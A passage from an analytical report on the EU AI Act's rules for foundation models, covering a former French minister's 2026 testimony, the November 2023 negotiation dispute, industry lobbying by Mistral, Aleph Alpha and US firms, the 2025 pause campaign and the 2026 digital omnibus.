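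O's support in 2022 for more regulation of AI does not necessarily conflict with the letter, since he could want more regulation and still think that Parliament had regulated the wrong thing. His willingness at the time to do without a transatlantic framework is harder to reconcile with the letter, which called such a framework a priority and said the credibility of any safeguards depended on it.

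O answered questions about this under oath on 13 May 2026, before a National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependence. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, put it to him that his position had shifted as the AI Act took shape, and that he was working for Mistral by the end. He replied that his positions had not changed "d'un iota" (one iota) and offered to send her quotations (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026).

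In his 2026 testimony, as in his comments to Reuters three years earlier, he objected to regulating a technology instead of its uses. He borrowed an illustration from Luc Julia, the Renault scientist who had also signed the letter: no law regulates hammers, but you may not hit anyone with one. He also regretted the delay to the Act's rules for high-risk uses, particularly those involving children. By then he was running a company that sold educational AI products to parents, and he acknowledged that such rules were not good for his business. This is fairly good evidence that his distinction between technology and use doesn't just serve his financial interests.

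All of this dates from after he acquired his stake in Mistral. To rebut Chatelain, he would need a statement about models that he made before April 2023. The known record of his time in office is inconclusive. He led the digital work of France's Council presidency when it drew up its requirements for general-purpose AI. He could have supported the Council's approach, which tied such duties to high-risk uses, without contradicting himself.

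He wrongly testified that the provisions he had criticised in public came into the Act in September 2023, but the letter he organised had already attacked Parliament's text in June. He also told the inquiry that the Commission had decided to regulate large models after an open letter from Elon Musk, although Parliament had written the duties for those models in Article 28b.

He was speaking without notes, three years after the events, and said he could not remember which article was at issue. He may have been thinking of the proposals to regulate models above a certain level of computing power, which negotiators took up in autumn 2023 and which he criticised at length in the same hearing. The mistake doesn't affect the question of his interests, because he already held his Mistral shares in June 2023.

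## The negotiations, the final law and the later campaigns

Negotiators rewrote the rules for foundation models, as the executives had asked, but only after a dispute in November 2023 that put the whole Act at risk. In October, they were still working on a tiered approach, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most capable. Providers in the top tier would have needed a strong plan for reducing risks and regular checks by independent auditors, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten companies would fall into this tier, including Google, OpenAI and Meta.

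Tiers would have resolved one of the signatories' complaints, since small models would no longer have had the same duties as very powerful ones. They would not have satisfied O, because they were based on models' capabilities and he objected to regulating a technology instead of its uses. For the largest developers, the plan was stricter than Article 28b, which had mentioned testing by independent experts only as one option.

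### The dispute of November 2023

The talks broke down on 9 and 10 November. France, Germany and Italy rejected an approach proposed by Spain, which held the Council presidency, and opposed any rules for foundation models. Parliament's negotiators walked out.

On 15 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, Benifei said negotiators could take the rules out of the Act and leave them to a future AI council and to implementing acts, though delegating was "not the desired scenario". This option was close to the executives' own proposal.

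Three days later the three governments circulated a joint paper calling for a code of conduct and "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would publish technical data sheets on their models, including the intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would draw up guidelines. Developers would face sanctions only after repeatedly breaching the code. The governments argued that the risks lie in applications "rather than in the technology itself", as O had argued in June.

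However, the governments asked for weaker enforcement than the executives, who had accepted enforced safety testing in the English version of their letter. Agence Europe's summary of the joint paper mentions no safety tests, and the paper proposed no penalty for a first breach.

Axel Voss, the conservative MEP who had opposed classing chatbots as high-risk, also rejected the paper. He wrote that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, and that Parliament was asking for exactly that. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, also describes a compromise text from the Commission that avoided the term "foundation model" and would have required developers of particularly powerful general-purpose models to document them and accept official monitoring. Meyer thought this text was so far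 from Parliament's position that the talks would probably run into 2024, but Parliament and the governments reached a deal in December, after 36 hours of negotiations.

### What survived of Article 28b

The final Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models" and keeps two levels of duties. Under Article 53, every provider must document its model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in early 2024 that only GPT-4 was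 above the threshold.

| Duty in Article 28b, for all models unless stated | Final Act |
| --- | --- |
| Identify and reduce foreseeable risks | Only for models with systemic risk |
| Appropriate safety and cybersecurity, with testing | Only for models with systemic risk |
| Documentation and instructions for companies building on the model | All models except most open-source ones |
| Data governance, including checks for bias | No separate duty, but the documentation must describe the data |
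| Cut and measure energy use | Report known or estimated energy use in the documentation |
| Quality management system | Dropped |
| Registration in a public database | Dropped, but providers must notify the Commission of models with systemic risk |
| Generative models: notice to people dealing with AI | Kept, as a duty on providers of AI systems |
| Generative models: safeguards against illegal content | No separate duty |
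| Generative models: summary of copyrighted training data | Extended to all models and all training content |

Parliament had refused the open-source exception, which was valuable to a company like Mistral that released models openly. But the final law set higher maximum fines than Parliament's draft. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a model provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €10 million or 2% for breaches of Article 28b in the draft.

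An AI Office inside the Commission supervises the models and oversees codes of practice. Experts draft these codes with providers and others, and providers can use them to show that they comply. The signatories had wanted this kind of arrangement, but without binding duties.

| What the signatories wanted | What the final Act contains | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No heavy regulation of models "regardless of their use cases" | Light duties for all models, heavy ones for the most powerful, whatever the use | Partly met |
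| Duty of care and safety testing before release | Risk assessment and testing only for models with systemic risk | Partly met |
| Standard labelling of AI-generated content | Machine-readable marking of AI output and disclosure of deep fakes | Met |
| Only broad principles in law | Binding duties, with much of the detail in codes of practice | Partly met |
| An expert EU regulator that keeps adapting the rules | An AI Office, a panel of independent experts, and a threshold that the Commission can change | Largely met |
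| Dialogue with business | Providers take part in drafting the codes | Met |
| A binding transatlantic framework | None | Refused |

The final law spared most developers the duties to reduce risks and test their models, which were the heaviest in Parliament's draft. These duties were the closest to what the signatories had accepted in their letter, so the signatories got more relief than they had asked for.

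### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the governments

Corporate Europe Observatory says that lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales". Mistral had 22 employees, and its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department responsible for digital policy, just over two months after the company was created. Mistral and Dust, another French start-up, also attended a dinner with President Macron. Stanislas Polu of Dust, who had signed the letter, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state" act on it the next. This is unusually direct testimony of influence, but it is unclear from the quoted words whether the state's action concerned the AI Act.

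O wrote that the rules for foundation models would in practice prohibit European large language models from emerging. He and Mensch sat on the French government's committee on generative AI, alongside employees of Google, Meta and Renault.

Aleph Alpha had not signed the letter, but between June and November 2023 it had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, also met the whole cabinet at a retreat in August. In lobbying papers that the German group LobbyControl obtained, the company argued that the EU should regulate applications, not models. The German government adopted the same position. After talks with French and Italian officials and industry representatives in October, the economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly" rules that would include general-purpose AI.

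American companies lobbied as well. The US government also circulated suggested edits in August, according to *Byte by byte*. In September Google told governments that the rules should cover only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses. Microsoft wanted to remove the references to independent experts from Article 28b. Meta sent member states a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions. By 13 October Microsoft was asking for duties only on the most capable models, while Google opposed a special tier for them. Neither company got what it wanted, since the final Act covers all general-purpose models and puts extra duties on the most powerful.

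*Byte by byte* also counts 277 meetings on AI that MEPs registered in 2023, 185 of them with companies and trade associations. Senior Commission officials held 97, 84 of them with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. These numbers are good evidence that industry had far more access than its critics, but weak evidence about what happened in November. The group collected the Parliament data on 12 October, before the talks broke down, and 225 of the 277 meetings took place before the June vote and therefore before the letter. The count covers only meetings that MEPs registered with a mention of AI or a similar term. The group's later article puts industry's share of the Commission meetings at 78% instead of 87%, presumably because it covers more of the year.

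The counts have a more basic weakness as evidence that lobbying changed the law. Companies' registered meetings with MEPs peaked at 67 in March 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory may be right that this lobbying persuaded MEPs not to class all general-purpose AI as high-risk, but three months later Parliament still approved Article 28b, which contained duties the same companies opposed. The decisive resistance in November came from national governments, whose meetings are not in either count.

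Those governments also had their own reasons. Meyer points to Germany's enthusiasm for Aleph Alpha, which had funding from SAP and Bosch, and to France's hopes for Mistral. In April 2023, two months before the open letter, an internal memo in the German economy ministry had recommended raising the ministry's profile in AI. France and Germany were also partly returning to the Council's 2022 position. Lobbying probably made them more determined and gave them arguments, but the evidence doesn't show that they would have accepted Parliament's draft without the lobbying. The evidence for the letter's influence is even weaker, since nearly all of it concerns private access.

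### The Microsoft deal

In February 2024, two months after the political agreement, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft invested €15 million, and Mistral was to train and distribute its models on Microsoft's servers. The deal was awkward for Mistral because its backers had argued for European technological sovereignty. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying, and the Commission said it would look into the partnership under competition law.

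The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the deal was already in preparation during the negotiations. He reported that people involved had noticed the big American companies lobbying less towards the end. That is consistent with the suspicion, but the companies may also have lobbied less because they saw that France was already making their case. The €15 million was small compared with the €105 million that Mistral had raised within weeks of its founding.

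Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis called it "fine". By then, both men had an interest in reassuring customers and investors. Still, the head of a company that had signed the letter said he could accept binding duties on models, as long as they did not force him to disclose trade secrets.

### The campaign for a pause

In July 2025 business leaders wrote again, to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and three of her colleagues. Their "Stop the Clock" letter asked for a two-year pause before key duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models took effect. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst, organised the letter. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, one of the three organisers of the 2023 letter, signed for the coalition. She was by then a managing director of General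 Catalyst, according to Valve World Expo's *AI EU AI Champions Initiative launched*.

Press counts of the signatories ranged from 44 to 49, but the coalition's website lists 58 names. Twenty of them are also on the 2023 list, including Mensch, Samuelian-Werve of Alan, Alexandre Bompard of Carrefour and Christian Bruch of Siemens Energy. The new list also includes the chief executive of Airbus, who had not signed in 2023, but it does not include O.

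The signatories now also wanted to delay the rules for high-risk uses, the core of the risk-based approach that the 2023 letter had defended. Their main complaint was now uncertainty, because the guidelines and standards were not ready. Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025) quotes Hugo Weber of Mirakl, a software company whose co-founder signed both letters. Weber was "comfortable with 90% of the AI Act" but said nobody could define when a user who modified a system became a provider. He also feared that American companies would withhold their latest models from Europe, an argument missing from the 2023 letter.

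More than 30 start-ups had made a similar appeal days earlier. According to EDRi's *Open letter* (2025), 52 experts, academics and organisations wrote to the Commission on 9 July to oppose any delay. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission did not agree to a general grace period. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August.

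The Commission had already made a concession on liability, about which the 2023 signatories had complained. Some months earlier, it had dropped a separate law on compensation for harm caused by AI, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*.

### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. Trade associations pressed for more than it offered. In its *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), published in March, DigitalEurope asked whether the changes would be an "administrative clean-up" or a boost to competitiveness. It put the cost of complying with regulation across the EU at around €500 billion a year, a figure that does not separate out the AI Act's share.

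When negotiators resumed talks after a stalemate in 2026, the heads of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens published a joint appeal warning of deindustrialisation, heise online's *Wake-up call from industry* reported. Mistral is the only company whose chief executive signed the 2023 letter, the 2025 call for a pause and the 2026 appeal. The chief executives of Siemens and SAP had not joined the 2025 call but had asked for a revision of the Act in a newspaper interview, according to Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP*.

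Negotiators agreed on the AI part of the omnibus on 7 May 2026, according to *AI Act Omnibus*, an article by the German industry federation BDI. Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release. The Council had given its final approval by the end of the month, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the AI part is now law.

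The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for AI built into regulated products will apply from August 2028. Machinery makers no longer face overlapping safety rules. Some providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with a transparency duty. Lawmakers also added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which create fake nude images of people.

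The omnibus did not postpone the duties on providers of general-purpose models, whom the Commission has been able to fine since August 2026. The campaigners won most of the delay they wanted for high-risk uses but none for general-purpose models, the subject of the original letter.

Late standards, as well as politics, caused the delay. According to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing by Parliament's research service, European standardisation bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards that high-risk providers were to rely on, and published the first only in October 2026. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has only gained time.

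The package's proposals on data rules were still undecided in June, when Siemens (2026) asked lawmakers to repeal the requirement to transfer product data that manufacturers collect. That requirement can matter more to an industrial company than anything in the chapter on AI models.

### Snabe's appointment

About four weeks after the omnibus agreement, the Commission named Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens and a signatory of the 2023 letter, as its first special envoy for industrial AI. The post is unpaid and runs until 31 March 2027, and he agreed to suspend his seats on the advisory boards of Google Cloud and the AI company C3.ai. Led by Benifei, 41 MEPs asked what would prevent "undue influence by one industrial actor" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*). The Commission saw no conflict of interest in his role at Siemens.

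Transparency International's EU office and three other groups had written to the Commission in June with similar concerns. On 10 September the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry. The Ombudsman asked the Commission to remedy its failure to answer the groups' letter, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026). That immediate subject is narrower than the inquiry into the appointment that Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026) described in *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*.

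On 30 November 2026, Snabe gave von der Leyen his first report. The report sets out a plan to speed up the use of AI in key industries by 2030 and has no legal force, according to The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026). He said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, as Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reported.

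### Whether companies and capital left

Mistral's history does not match the signatories' 2023 warning that companies and capital could leave Europe. It raised its first €105 million after two parliamentary committees had approved Article 28b, and its valuation has since reached $24 billion. Aleph Alpha raised $500 million in 2023, while the negotiators were still arguing about the rules for models.

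Mistral's growth is a weak test of the signatories' warning, which was about Article 28b. That article never became law, and Mistral grew under a lighter regime with an exception for open models. A defender of the letter could say that investment stayed because the rules changed. Mistral's first funding round is better evidence, since its investors faced Parliament's draft, but they may have expected the governments to weaken it. One successful company is also no guide to how many founders started elsewhere or never started.

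O replies to those who cite Mistral that its founders set it up before the Act. He is right about the timing, but most of the company's growth came after the December deal. The rapporteurs had also proposed separate duties for general-purpose AI six weeks before the founders started the company in Paris, so the prospect of regulation did not deter them.

The predicted productivity gap is even harder to test. Snabe's warning suggests that Europe is still behind, as it was in 2023. The Commission could not fine a model provider until August 2026, so the final rules have been fully enforceable for only four months.
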